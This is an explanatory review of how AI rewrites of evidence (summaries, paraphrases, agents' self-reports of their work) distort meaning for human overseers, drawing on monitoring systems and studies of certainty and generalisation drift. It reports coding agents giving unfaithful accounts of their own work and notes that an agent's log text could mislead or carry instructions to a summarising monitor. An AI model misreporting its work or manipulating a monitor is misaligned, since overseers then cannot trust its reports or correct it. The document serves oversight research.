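# Meaning drift when AI systems rewrite evidence for human overseers

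## Background: how evidence is rewritten and what counts as drift

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling software tools as it goes. The overseer is the person who must judge the agent's conduct. Overseers could in principle read the full record of those steps, but most read a shorter version that a model wrote from it, such as a summary, paraphrase, translation or report. This version is a rewrite, and the original text or log is its source record. Meaning drift is a difference between what the source record supports and what the rewrite leads a reader to believe.

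Researchers have measured drift most often in science, medicine and news, where they can compare an original with its rewrite. They have only recently begun measuring it in rewrites of agent logs, so some claims about AI oversight rest on findings from those older fields.

### Why overseers read rewrites

An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its messages, tool calls and tool results on one task. Developers measure its length in tokens, the word fragments that models process. An English word averages about one and a third tokens. Transluce, a research organisation that builds software for analysing agent transcripts, says that a single transcript can have hundreds of thousands of tokens. *IdeaTrail* (2026) contains 1,170 trajectories from agents working on scientific ideas. Of these, 1,153 exceed 64,000 tokens, 347 exceed 128,000, and the longest has 255,865.

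Tasks that involve several agents produce far more text. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, examined a run in which an agent had to turn a research brief into a finished machine-learning paper. The agent made about 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents. The run generated about 13 million tokens, 89% of them by the sub-agents. A person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 650 hours to read it all.

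Many trajectories are much shorter. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) drew 300 from a benchmark of airline and retail customer service. Their median length was 3,600 tokens, or ten minutes' reading. A company that stores thousands of them still cannot have people read each one, and it may need to review them all again whenever it adopts a new rule.

Reviewers need time to read the evidence, and they also have to piece it together. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out that the evidence for one decision is scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files. For example, an agent that drops incomplete records from a dataset changes the population that the analysis describes, but a reader will notice this only by connecting the deletion with the conclusion. Pilditch and colleagues add that making these connections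 takes subject expertise, which is scarce and does not grow with the volume of transcripts.

According to *Parsing the Stream* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026), a trajectory becomes too long for both the human observer and the agent, whose working context has a fixed size. Agents handle this by compaction, which replaces the older part of the context with a summary. The paper-writing agent went through eight compactions. After compaction, an agent describes its work partly from a rewrite of its own earlier steps.

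### From record to overseer

In the simplest case, one model reads the record, writes a summary and gives it to a person. Working systems often have more stages. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for misuse of a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. A model first condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a few hundred tokens covering the user's intent, any real-world outcomes and details such as the languages used. A second pass combines many of these summaries, typically from a single user, into a report that describes the overall pattern, cites representative interactions and grades the potential harm. The grade determines which reports go to human reviewers. A reviewer reads the report first and, if it points to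 a likely violation, opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

The reviewer thus starts from a summary of summaries and returns to the source mainly when something in that summary seems to warrant it. This makes exaggerations easier to catch than omissions. A reviewer who opens the interaction will probably notice if the first stage exaggerated it. But if the first stage left out the harmful part, the reviewer has no reason to open the interaction, and detection depends on the conventional classifiers that Anthropic also runs.

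Sometimes the next reader is also a model. In the system that Nagarajan and colleagues tested, a writer model turns each trajectory into a ledger, a short factual account without verdicts. A monitor, a model that reads records of another model's conduct and flags problems, later checks the ledger against a rule. On one benchmark, the monitor reads about 2,100 tokens per check instead of about 30,000. Because it never sees the trajectory, it cannot recover a fact that the writer dropped.

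In both of these systems a third model does the rewriting, whereas a self-report is the agent's own account of its work. Developers who delegate a coding task commonly return to a self-report, and Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, observe that it often becomes the primary account of what the agent changed and established. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, contrast the self-report with the log of tool calls, which the agent does not write. The software around the model records each call as it happens.

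When an agent misdescribes its own trajectory, the error is part of the conduct that the overseer is supposed to judge, whether the agent misread a tool result or did something worse. An error by a third model is instead a fault in the overseer's tools. The agent can still influence a third model's description, because the agent wrote much of the record, and its text can mislead a summariser or even contain instructions to it. Nagarajan and colleagues tell their monitor to ignore any instructions inside the record. Sumers and colleagues keep their exact summarising prompt secret to make attacks on it harder.

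Identifying the source record also takes some care, because an agent's log can already be a description of events. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve people supervise a web-browsing agent through an interface that lists the agent's steps in words, with summaries in between and screenshots beside them. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items into a pizza order and believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. The source record in this case was the cart, against which the log could be checked.

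### The kinds of drift

A claim is one checkable statement in a rewrite. It is unsupported if the source record either contradicts it or fails to establish it. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) covers patient summaries that a model writes from hospital notes. Its labelling guide gives the two cases separate labels, and according to the guide, most errors are additions without support. Yang and colleagues also separate the two cases for coding agents, and caution that a gap in the record does not make a claim false. An agent that reports a working fix without having run the program may be right, but the overseer has no grounds yet for believing it.

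Other kinds of drift keep the subject of a claim but change its scope or strength. Overgeneralisation applies a result to a wider group or range of conditions than the source covers, as when a summary presents a test on one operating system as a finding about all of them. Certainty distortion changes how confidently the text expresses a claim. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of evidence suggesting that X "may cause" Y being rewritten as the conclusion that X causes Y. They treat certainty as separate from factual accuracy because the confident version can be true and still misstate how much the original evidence showed. Rewriting can also change how severe an event sounds. If a log records that a server blocked an agent's attempt to delete a backup, "the agent ran into a permissions issue" is literally defensible but makes the event sound trivial.

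*DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a catalogue of errors in summaries of conversations, includes two ways attribution can shift. A summary may credit a statement to the wrong speaker, or it may present what a speaker said as fact. Although the catalogue covers dialogue, the second error can also occur in summaries of agent trajectories, which mix tool results with the agent's remarks about them. A summary that turns "the agent said the tests passed" into "the tests passed" presents the agent's claim as if it were a test result.

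An omission is something in the source record that the rewrite leaves out. Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, asked language models to summarise videos, including one of a car hitting a pedestrian, and reports that most of the summaries omitted the most central event. Omission is the hardest kind of drift to define, because every useful summary omits nearly everything. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that coding agents mention about one in eleven of their logged actions when they report on their own work, and few developers would want to hear about the other ten if they were routine file reads. An omission counts as meaning drift when the missing item would have changed the reader's conclusion, which depends on what the reader was trying to decide.

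### Checking a rewrite claim by claim

To measure drift, researchers usually split a rewrite into claims and check them one at a time. *MaxIM* (2026), a paper on training models to summarise, instructs a model to break the passage into complete sentences that each express a single fact, replace words such as "they" and "it" with the nouns they stand for, and leave out no factual information. The pieces must stay meaningful. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives "James was born in 1998" as a sentence to keep whole, since splitting it into "James was born" and "1998 exists" loses the year of his birth.

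Next, a person or an automatic checker compares each claim with the source. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not supported. The rewrite's precision is the fraction of its claims that are supported.

The result depends on the checker's accuracy, but also on how much inference the guide allows and how the claims are worded. The clinical guide allows general medical advice that is not in the hospital notes, while a stricter guide would count it as an error. Wording matters because splitting a summary into claims rewrites it and can change its meaning. In an example from *Distill and Align Decomposition*, a 0.25% rise in interest rates becomes 0.5% after splitting. Similarly, if the splitter dropped a "may", the summary would be wrongly marked as overstating the evidence.

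Even a perfect checker would miss omissions, because the list of claims comes from the rewrite, and a fact the rewrite leaves out is not on that list. Finding omissions requires listing the facts in the source and checking whether the rewrite covers each one. The share covered is the recall. Jafari and colleagues built their fact lists from Wikipedia and web searches to grade long answers, but the same calculation works with a log as the source. They also compute a weighted recall, in which a model rates each fact's importance, so that missing a central fact lowers the score more than missing a marginal one.

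Human raters can check a summary's accuracy and completeness directly by comparing it with the original. Anthropic's staff did this for first-stage summaries of interactions, rating accuracy and completeness separately. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether the use was harmful. A summary could have minor deficiencies and still meet either standard.

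### An invented example

In this invented example, a coding agent has been repairing a failing program. The left-hand column lists the five facts in the log. The rewrite reads: "The agent cleared the cache, the cache caused the failure and all tests passed."

| Fact in the log | What the rewrite does with it |
|---|---|
| 41 of 43 tests passed | Contradicts it: "all tests passed" |
| The test runner skipped the other two | Leaves it out |
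| The server refused the agent's attempt to delete a backup | Leaves it out |
| A stale cache "may" have caused the failure | Raises the certainty: the cache "caused" it |
| The agent cleared the cache | Keeps it intact |

The log supports one of the rewrite's three claims, so precision is one third. The rewrite accurately keeps one of the log's five facts, so recall is one fifth. The labels depend on what else the log contains. If it recorded that 41 tests passed but gave no total, it would neither support nor contradict "all tests passed."

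Now suppose a more cautious model writes only "The agent cleared the cache." Precision rises to 100%, since the log supports the single claim. Recall stays at one fifth. An overseer who checks the sentence against the log will find it correct. Unless they read the rest of the log, they will not learn that the agent tried to delete a backup, which is probably the only event that needed human attention.

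Weighting the facts by importance shows this. Suppose the refused deletion has a weight of 1 and the other four facts have 0.25 each, for a total of 2. The sentence about the cache then scores 0.25 out of 2, or 12.5%, while a sentence of similar length about the refused deletion would score 50%. Both the log and the weights are invented for this example. In real use, someone has to choose weights that suit the overseer's purpose, possibly before anyone knows what the overseer will need to ask.

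### Frequency, direction and unit

Belem and colleagues' definitions distinguish how often rewrites drift from the direction in which they drift. They subtract the certainty expressed in the source from the certainty expressed in the rewrite, and count the share of cases in which the difference is not zero. They then count the upward and downward shifts separately. Suppose two models each alter the certainty of 30 rewrites in 100. The first makes 15 more confident and 15 less, while the second makes 27 more confident and 3 less. Both models drift equally often, but only the second gives a regular reader a systematically inflated picture of how certain the sources are.

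An error rate also depends on whether it counts claims, sentences or whole reports. In the invented log, two of the first rewrite's three claims are unsupported, so the error rate by claim is 67%. By sentence or by report it is 100%, because the whole rewrite is one sentence. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of 435 reports by coding agents. The rate by claim is lower: the precision and recall they give for their detector, on 2,356 claims from 409 of those reports, imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful. Such claims also cluster, with three or more in 57 of the 435 reports, so a reader cannot work out one rate from the other alone.

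## Scientific and medical claims come out broader and more certain

Researchers have measured how much models overgeneralise claims and distort their certainty when rewriting abstracts, journal articles and X-ray reports. None of the models in these studies rewrote an agent's log.

### Summaries with broader conclusions

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Of the summaries, 4,300 covered 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. The other 600 covered 100 full-length articles on clinical studies.

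A conclusion counted as generalised if it made a generic statement, used the present tense or recommended an action. A generic statement describes a whole category without saying how many of its members it covers, as in "statins reduce cardiovascular events". The present tense can extend a result beyond the people in the study. Researchers reported that drinking coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats, which a ChatGPT summary changed to coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Another research team wrote that its findings had implications for government communicators, and Claude 2's summary turned this into a recommendation that communicators consider more formal designs.

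Two coders applied these criteria. A third recoded 100 texts without knowing which came from models. Peters and Chin-Yee report agreement between 0.79 and 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The clearest results come from the 100 medical abstracts, of which only 20 had generalised conclusions. The table shows how many summaries had generalised conclusions for the six models that received all three versions of the request.

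| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee's headline finding is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. These figures are the counts in the table minus the 20 originals that were already generalised. DeepSeek's count was 46 under the plain request (46 − 20 = 26), and LLaMA's was 93 when told to avoid inaccuracies (93 − 20 = 73). The figures understate how often the models broadened a narrow conclusion, because only 80 abstracts had one to begin with. LLaMA broadened 73 of those 80, or 91%.

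The range does not apply to scientific writing in general. Of all 200 abstracts, 108 already had generalised conclusions, which means that 88 of the 100 from general science journals did. A model summarising the general science abstracts therefore had few conclusions left to broaden.

Models also differed widely. Summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo and all three Claude versions did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse, but the trend is uneven. Under the plain request, the count rose from 19 with Claude 2 to 40 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but fell from 65 with ChatGPT-4o to 41 with ChatGPT-4.5. Developers have since released successors to all ten models, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on models from 2026. The 2025 rates therefore show that capable models can overgeneralise heavily, but they are weak evidence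 of how often current models do.

### Comparison with expert summaries

For the 100 full-length articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek combined as in the experts' summaries. The regression results imply an odds ratio of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo and 29 for DeepSeek.

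These are odds ratios, which look larger than the corresponding ratios of rates. LLaMA's summaries raised the share of generalised conclusions from 20% to 89%, which is less than a fivefold increase, but the odds rose about 32-fold. The phrase "nearly five times more likely" in the paper's abstract is therefore easy to misread.

The digest is also a demanding comparison because specialists write it for other specialists. Peters and Chin-Yee note that university press offices have stronger incentives to exaggerate, so their summaries might have been closer to the models' summaries.

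### Does a broader sentence mislead anyone?

Peters and Chin-Yee judged the summaries against the original wording and did not ask whether the evidence would have justified a broader claim. Some of the changes they found clearly matter. A trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide compared two weekly doses with a placebo over 26 weeks in young people and found no effect on body mass index. The abstract specified most of the participants' other treatments. LLaMA's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. DeepSeek's summary of another study said that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with less cancer where the abstract had "was associated", but kept both the comparison group and the patient group. They coded both changes as overgeneralisations.

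Researchers disagree about whether a change of tense alone affects readers. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (2025) found that readers rated generic headlines as slightly more generalisable than headlines with the word "some", but no more so than past-tense headlines. If that holds for summaries, some of the shifts that Peters and Chin-Yee counted would not change what a lay reader believes.

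A later study found that tense does matter, at least when the readers include scientists. In *Generics in science communication*, published in *Public Understanding of Science*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 432 people and put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, collecting 50 responses from each. Participants read 18 one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine, each worded as a bare generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". They rated how widely each finding applied on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people.

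Overall, ratings were 0.36 points lower for past-tense findings than for generic ones. Peters and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the headline study's because their sample included experts. Psychologists and biomedical researchers lowered their ratings for the past tense more than laypeople did.

The groups also read the generic statements differently. Compared with laypeople, psychologists rated them 0.32 points lower and biomedical researchers 0.48 lower, while ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 higher and DeepSeek 0.53 higher. DeepSeek's ratings were therefore about one point above the biomedical researchers'. On credibility, ChatGPT-5 was more than a point above laypeople. A model may therefore read a scientist's generic sentence as a statement about nearly everyone, even when the scientist had unstated limits in mind.

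The survey also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect. Only 6% of people chose the bare generic, while 64% preferred "this study suggests". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time; its stated reason was that hedging can "dilute the message". DeepSeek preferred "this study suggests" in 56% of its responses, even though it had given generics the broadest reading of any group. How broadly a model interprets generics therefore seems to be a poor guide to how readily it will use them. Neither model had to summarise anything, so the study does not replicate the 2025 test.

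### Measuring a change in certainty

To measure certainty distortion, Belem and colleagues needed to tell whether a rewrite sounds more certain than its source. They tried scoring both texts with existing certainty classifiers and subtracting, but the classifiers gave almost every confident sentence a score near the maximum, so increases in certainty barely changed the score. One classifier scored a sentence at 0.997 when the findings "suggested the importance" of something and at 0.999 when they "strongly support" it.

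They therefore had a model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts directly. The texts were labelled Text A and Text B, with no indication of which was the original, and the model picked one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It then repeated the comparison with the order reversed. If the two answers favoured different texts, the pair was counted as unchanged. If both favoured the same text but differed in strength, the weaker answer was used.

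To validate this judge, 129 people compared 240 pairs in the same way. They agreed with one another only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Coders agreed far more easily on verb tense than these annotators did on how sure a sentence sounds. Belem and colleagues then measured how closely each annotator's answers followed the average of the other annotators' answers. The mean rank correlation was 0.34 for individual annotators and 0.47 for the judge. The judge therefore predicts the average reader's answers better than one more human would, although 0.47 is still a moderate correlation.

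The judge may also raise false alarms. With an earlier version of its prompt, it detected 91 of 100 deliberate increases in certainty and 99 of 100 deliberate decreases, but it reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs written to match in certainty, nine upward and four downward. A measured distortion rate of about 13% could therefore be mostly false alarms, and these may lean upward.

### How often certainty changes, and in which direction

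The main experiments used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they were hedged. Five models paraphrased all the sentences. They also rewrote the scientific sentences as a *New York Times* journalist might and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewrites in which the judge found a change in certainty.

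| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

The lowest figure, 12.5%, is about what the judge's false alarms alone might produce. The others are well above that, but they include shifts the judge rated slight. Counting only clear shifts lowers the rates for news rewriting from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. An overseer who cares only about clear shifts should use the lower range.

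Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one paraphrase, Claude Haiku 4.5 stated that certain factors influence antibiotic prescribing, when the original said only that they "appear" to. In another rewrite, a heart outline that "appears top normal in size" became a heart of normal size. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama, however, raised and lowered the certainty of scientific sentences about equally often, and Llama lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences more often than it raised it.

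Models could raise certainty more often than they lower it just because most of the sources were hedged, since a hedged sentence has more room to go up than down. To check this, Belem and colleagues compared equally large groups of low-certainty and high-certainty sources. In science, four of the five models raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the low-certainty sentences and lowered it in 20% to 50% of the high-certainty ones. Claude and Gemini also raised certainty in about a fifth of the high-certainty sentences.

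Shortening accounts for part of the effect, since words such as "may" are easy to cut and shorter rewrites were more likely to raise certainty. But even among news rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models raised certainty in roughly 45% to 55% of cases. In many of the news rewrites, the models swapped one verb for another. For example, a source said that studies "provide evidence", and the rewrite said that scientists "have discovered" something.

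Larger models reduced the problem unevenly. In news rewrites, distortion fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% with Claude Opus 4.7, almost entirely because Opus made claims more confident less often. GPT-5.4 changed certainty in 46.1% of its news rewrites, slightly more than the small GPT-5.4 nano, but it made claims more confident in only 15.1% of rewrites and more tentative about twice as often. The tilt toward greater confidence is therefore common but not universal, and an overseer would need to measure it for the model that writes the summaries.

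All these figures come from single sentences, but an overseer usually reads a summary of a long document. Belem and colleagues also had the five models rewrite 500 whole abstracts and the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The judge compared only claims that appeared in both the source and the rewrite, so claims that the model dropped did not count. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims from abstracts, with increases 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. It changed in only 2% to 5% of the sentences from X-ray reports. These document-level figures are more relevant to oversight than the sentence-level ones, but less reliable because no human study has validated this version of the judge.

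### What happens after five paraphrases

Oversight systems often rewrite text that has already been rewritten. This can change facts and wording as well as certainty, but Belem and colleagues measured only changes in certainty. Each model paraphrased a sentence, then paraphrased its own paraphrase, up to five times, and the judge compared every version with the original.

Nearly all the change in the scientific sentences came with the first paraphrase, but increases in certainty kept accumulating in the X-ray sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In one chain, a statement that there "could be" tiny amounts of fluid around the lungs became a statement that the fluid "may be present", and finally that it is present.

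If every sentence had a 20% chance of becoming more certain at each of the five steps, regardless of what happened before, and never changed back, about 67% would have shifted by the end (1 − 0.8⁵). The observed figure, 40%, is far lower. After the first paraphrase, 80% of the sentences had not become more certain, and the next four paraphrases shifted a quarter of those, or about 7% per step.

So the 20% rate from the first step does not carry over to later ones, and compounding it would overstate how many sentences shift. The most likely reason is that some sentences are easier to strengthen than others. Half of the X-ray sentences were hedged, and a flat statement that the right lung is clear leaves a paraphraser little to strengthen. If only the hedged half could shift, with a 40% chance at each step, then 20% of all sentences would have shifted after one paraphrase and 46% after five,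 which is close to the observed figure. False alarms by the judge could also inflate the first-step rate while adding little at later steps. Reversals probably explain little of the gap, because Belem and colleagues found that X-ray sentences rarely reverted once the judge had marked them as more certain.

The medical curve was still rising at the fifth paraphrase, so the gap does not show that the process levels off. It also does not show that individual sentences stop drifting. A sentence that becomes more certain at every step counts only once, so the total can rise more slowly while sentences already counted keep changing.

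The 40% figure is also not a forecast for a real system, because in the experiment one model applied the same instruction to one sentence at a time. In Anthropic's two-stage monitoring, either stage could drop a hedged claim or pair it with stronger evidence.

### Instructions and sampling settings

Asking for accuracy, the simplest remedy, made matters worse in Peters and Chin-Yee's test. Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3). DeepSeek's count of generalised conclusions on the medical abstracts rose from 46 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, with its count falling from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the result to people thinking of a pink elephant when told not to, but say this explanation is untested. They tried only one wording, so the effect may depend on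 it.

A more specific instruction worked better for certainty. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning of the text, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the original degree of certainty. Together, the three instructions reduced distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% in scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewrites. Only the third instruction corrected the bias toward greater certainty. The first two reduced increases and decreases in certainty proportionally.

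With all three instructions, about 40% of the rewrites still expressed a different degree of certainty from the source. Someone who reads hundreds of summaries would no longer see certainty systematically overstated, but someone deciding on a single incident would have little more reason to trust the word "probably" in its summary. Belem and colleagues suggest, but did not test, comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting those that change the certainty.

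Studies disagree on whether lowering a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, reduces distortion. At temperature 0, the model picks the most likely word each time. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and recommended the lower setting for important work. Belem and colleagues found that temperature 0 increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly by making claims sound more certain. Both results could be right, because the studies used different models and measured different things. A developer who lowers the temperature to keep claims narrow might make them sound more certain.

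### How human writers compare

Belem and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that human writers also inflate about 30% of the scientific findings they report in the media. Using their own judge, they found a change in certainty in 23.9% of the human-written news sentences that accompany their scientific sentences, compared with 44% to 75% of the five models' news rewrites.

Of the two human figures, the 30% counts only inflated findings, while the 23.9% counts shifts in either direction. Neither provides a controlled comparison with models, because the journalists had read more than one sentence, had editors and were not trying to paraphrase. The 23.9% is more comparable to the models' rates because the same judge produced it, and the comparison suggests that the models did more than reproduce the habits of science journalism. For upward shifts alone, some models may do no worse than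 people. GPT-5.4's rate was 15.1%, although this was measured differently from the 30%.

Human writing may also be changing. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging language in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8% after ChatGPT came into use, while assertive language stayed level. This would fit with researchers using models that remove caution, but the comparison covers whole collections of abstracts and doesn't show which ones a model had edited. Belem and colleagues used 500 abstracts from 2020 to make sure that people had written them.

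### Would "may have accessed" survive a summary?

Suppose a security alert in an agent's record reads "the process may have accessed the credentials file", and a model summarises the record for an overseer. X-ray reports are the closest match in these studies, since they also contain hedged statements about one particular case. When rewriting uncertain X-ray sentences one at a time, most models raised the certainty of 25% to 30% of them. If models did the same with security alerts, the overseer would sometimes read that the process accessed the file.

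Hedges in radiology reports and in logs mean different things, however. A radiologist who writes "could represent pneumonia" is giving an expert judgement of an image. In a log, "may have accessed" often means that the process had permission to open the file but nothing recorded whether it did. Someone could still find out by checking another log, but an overseer who reads only "accessed" has no reason to check.

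Whether models would treat the two alike depends on why they raise certainty, which the studies do not establish. Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen claims they already accept as true and found no meaningful relationship. They suggest two other explanations. Models may have learned the conventions of particular kinds of writing, such as confident science news and carefully hedged radiology, in which case they could treat security logs differently from both, depending on how people usually write about incidents. Or training on human preferences may reward answers that sound decisive, in which case the tendency should also appear in summaries of logs. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* quotes Chin-Yee giving an explanation of the first kind for broad claims, that models may inherit them from their training texts.

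Greater certainty could make overseers more trusting or more suspicious, depending on the claim. Changing "may have accessed" to "accessed" makes an agent look worse, while changing "the patch may have fixed the fault" to "the patch fixed the fault" makes the agent look better. A summary might also describe an incident in a softer tone but with more certainty.

Overgeneralisation could affect logs too. If an agent asked for permission before deleting one file, the log supports "the agent asked before deleting the file". The generic version, "the agent asks before deleting files", describes a policy, which a single trajectory cannot establish. An overseer might rely on that claim when deciding what the agent may do unsupervised. Peters and Chin-Yee's coding would detect this change, but they applied it only to research texts.

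A direct test of this would need log entries where researchers know what the evidence supports, including some where a hedge marks a gap in the record. It would also have to measure what overseers do with the summaries, because a difference in certainty that readers barely notice may not change a decision to investigate. Belem and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about which of two sentences sounded more certain.

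## News, reviews and arguments tend to come out more neutral

A rewrite can keep every fact and still change how serious, hostile or alarming an event sounds. Studies have measured this in news, product reviews, interviews and argumentative essays, and usually found that models make the wording more neutral. Neither these studies nor the ones on scientific claims used an agent's log.

### An audit of three browsers

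*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) tested the web page summaries offered by Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. The study sampled 1,000 political articles from each of 15 US news outlets, five on the left, five in the centre and five on the right. In February and March 2026, a script opened each article in each browser, made the browser's default request for a summary and saved the result. After exclusions, 13,777 articles had a valid summary from all three browsers, or 41,331 summaries in total.

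When a test to check that the visitor was human kept a page from loading, Chrome sometimes still produced a plausible summary of it. The researchers searched screenshots for phrases from such tests and discarded 628 Chrome summaries, about 4% of those that had passed the earlier checks, but only seven each from Edge and Comet. These exclusions matter for oversight because someone reading one of the 628 summaries would have had no sign that the article was missing.

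To check accuracy, GPT-5.5 split each summary into self-contained sentences and compared each one with the article. It labelled a sentence supported only if the article supported every fact in it, contradicted if the article contradicted at least one fact, and unverifiable if the article neither supported nor contradicted at least one fact. GPT-5.5's labels matched human labels on 94% of 880 sentences. Two people who independently labelled 269 of those sentences agreed on 87%.

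The table gives the average percentage of sentences with each label, and the percentage of summaries in which every sentence was supported.

| Browser | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Fully supported summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3 | 1.8 | 9.9 | 25.3 |
| Comet | 83.4 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 42.1 |
| Chrome | 76.6 | 3.3 | 20.1 | 12.1 |
| Average | 82.8 | 2.5 | 14.7 | 26.5 |

Edge had the highest share of supported sentences, but Comet produced more summaries without any fault, possibly because its summaries are shorter or its errors cluster in fewer of them. The last column is more useful for an overseer who reads one summary per case. Roughly three in four summaries contained at least one sentence that the article did not fully support.

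Most of the faults were small. An annotator sorted the 163 faulty sentences, out of 880, by type. Only nine contained a claim with no basis in the article. One of these stated that Donald Trump had withheld details of immigration raids "due to security concerns", although the article gave no reason. The nine sentences came from nine different summaries, so invented claims affected 1% of sentences but 10% of the 90 summaries.

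Attribution errors were the most common type, with 51 cases. They often arose when a model combined two statements, so that "A said X" and "B said Y" became "A and B said X and Y". Another 37 sentences overstated or overinterpreted something the article implied. In 19 sentences the model added accurate background, such as the fact that two stock indices are Indian. One sentence labelled "contradicted" corrected a mistake in the article.

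Xia and colleagues consider most of these inaccuracies relatively minor, which seems fair for news readers. Attribution errors would matter more to an overseer, who has to distinguish an agent's remarks from its test results. Because this check starts from the rewrite, it cannot find omissions.

### Anger, negativity and fear

The audit also compared each article's tone with that of its summaries. GPT-5.2 graded anger and fear as absent, moderate or strong, and a separate classifier marked each text as negative or not. A change from strong to moderate counted as a reduction. The percentages below are averages over the three browsers.

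| | Articles with it | Reduced in | Articles without it | Introduced in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 8,198 | 56.1% | 5,579 | 2.3% |
| Negativity | 6,759 | 34.8% | 7,018 | 8.8% |
| Fear | 10,693 | 21.2% | 3,084 | 11.7% |

The two percentages for fear are fairly close but apply to groups of very different sizes. For an average browser, they amount to about 2,270 articles whose summaries expressed less fear and 360 whose summaries added it, a ratio of about six to one. The ratio is about 36 to one for anger and four to one for negativity.

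Some of these changes are probably labelling errors, since a wrong label on either an article or its summary can look like a change of tone. When the researchers compared the automatic labels with a person's on 25 articles and their 75 summaries, the two matched in 80% of cases for anger and 74% for fear. However, if errors were equally common in articles and summaries, the overall totals would have stayed about the same, but they fell. About 60% of the articles expressed anger, compared with 41% of Comet's summaries, 33% of Chrome's and 20% of Edge's. Strong anger appeared in 791 articles but only 37 of Edge's summaries.

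Length could explain part of the drop in anger, since a short summary might leave out angry passages without softening the sentences that remain. The audit does not separate omission from changes in wording, and an overseer would want to know which was responsible.

### Uneven treatment of partisan articles

GPT-5.2 also labelled each text as favourable, neutral or hostile towards each of the two main US parties. On average, 41.2% of the 835 articles favourable to the Republicans received a more neutral summary, compared with 22.6% of the 4,203 hostile ones. For the Democrats, the rates were almost equal, at 34.9% for favourable articles and 33.3% for hostile ones.

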